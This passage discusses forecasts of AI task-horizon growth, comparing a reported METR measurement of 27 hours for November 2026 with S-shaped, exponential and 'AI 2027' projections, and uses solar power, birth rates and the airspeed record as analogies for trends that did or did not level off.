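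METR's measurement for November 2026 was 27 hours. The S-shaped curve from Ge and colleagues had leveled off at a little over three hours, and METR's original seven-month exponential trend, continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives eight. The measurement was well above both, but far below the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which expected models to be doing tasks that take people months, or hundreds of hours. However, if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up research by an amount that *AI 2027* didn't expect until five months later.

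Forecasters have misjudged other trends in both directions. Alexander cites solar power and birth rates as trends that people predicted would level off too early. Official forecasters repeatedly expected yearly solar installations to flatten out, but they kept climbing. Demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to stabilize or recover, but in many countries they kept falling. His example of a curve that did flatten is the airspeed record, which has stood since 1976.

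The solar forecasters had no good reason to expect growth to stop when they did, because panels kept getting cheaper. Aircraft engineers could at least point to drag and cost. The closest equivalent for AI is the cost of compute, which will probably slow the growth of spending from around 2029. We can't work out from this the number of hours at which METR's curve should flatten, because nobody knows how much of the recent growth came from compute and how much from better methods.
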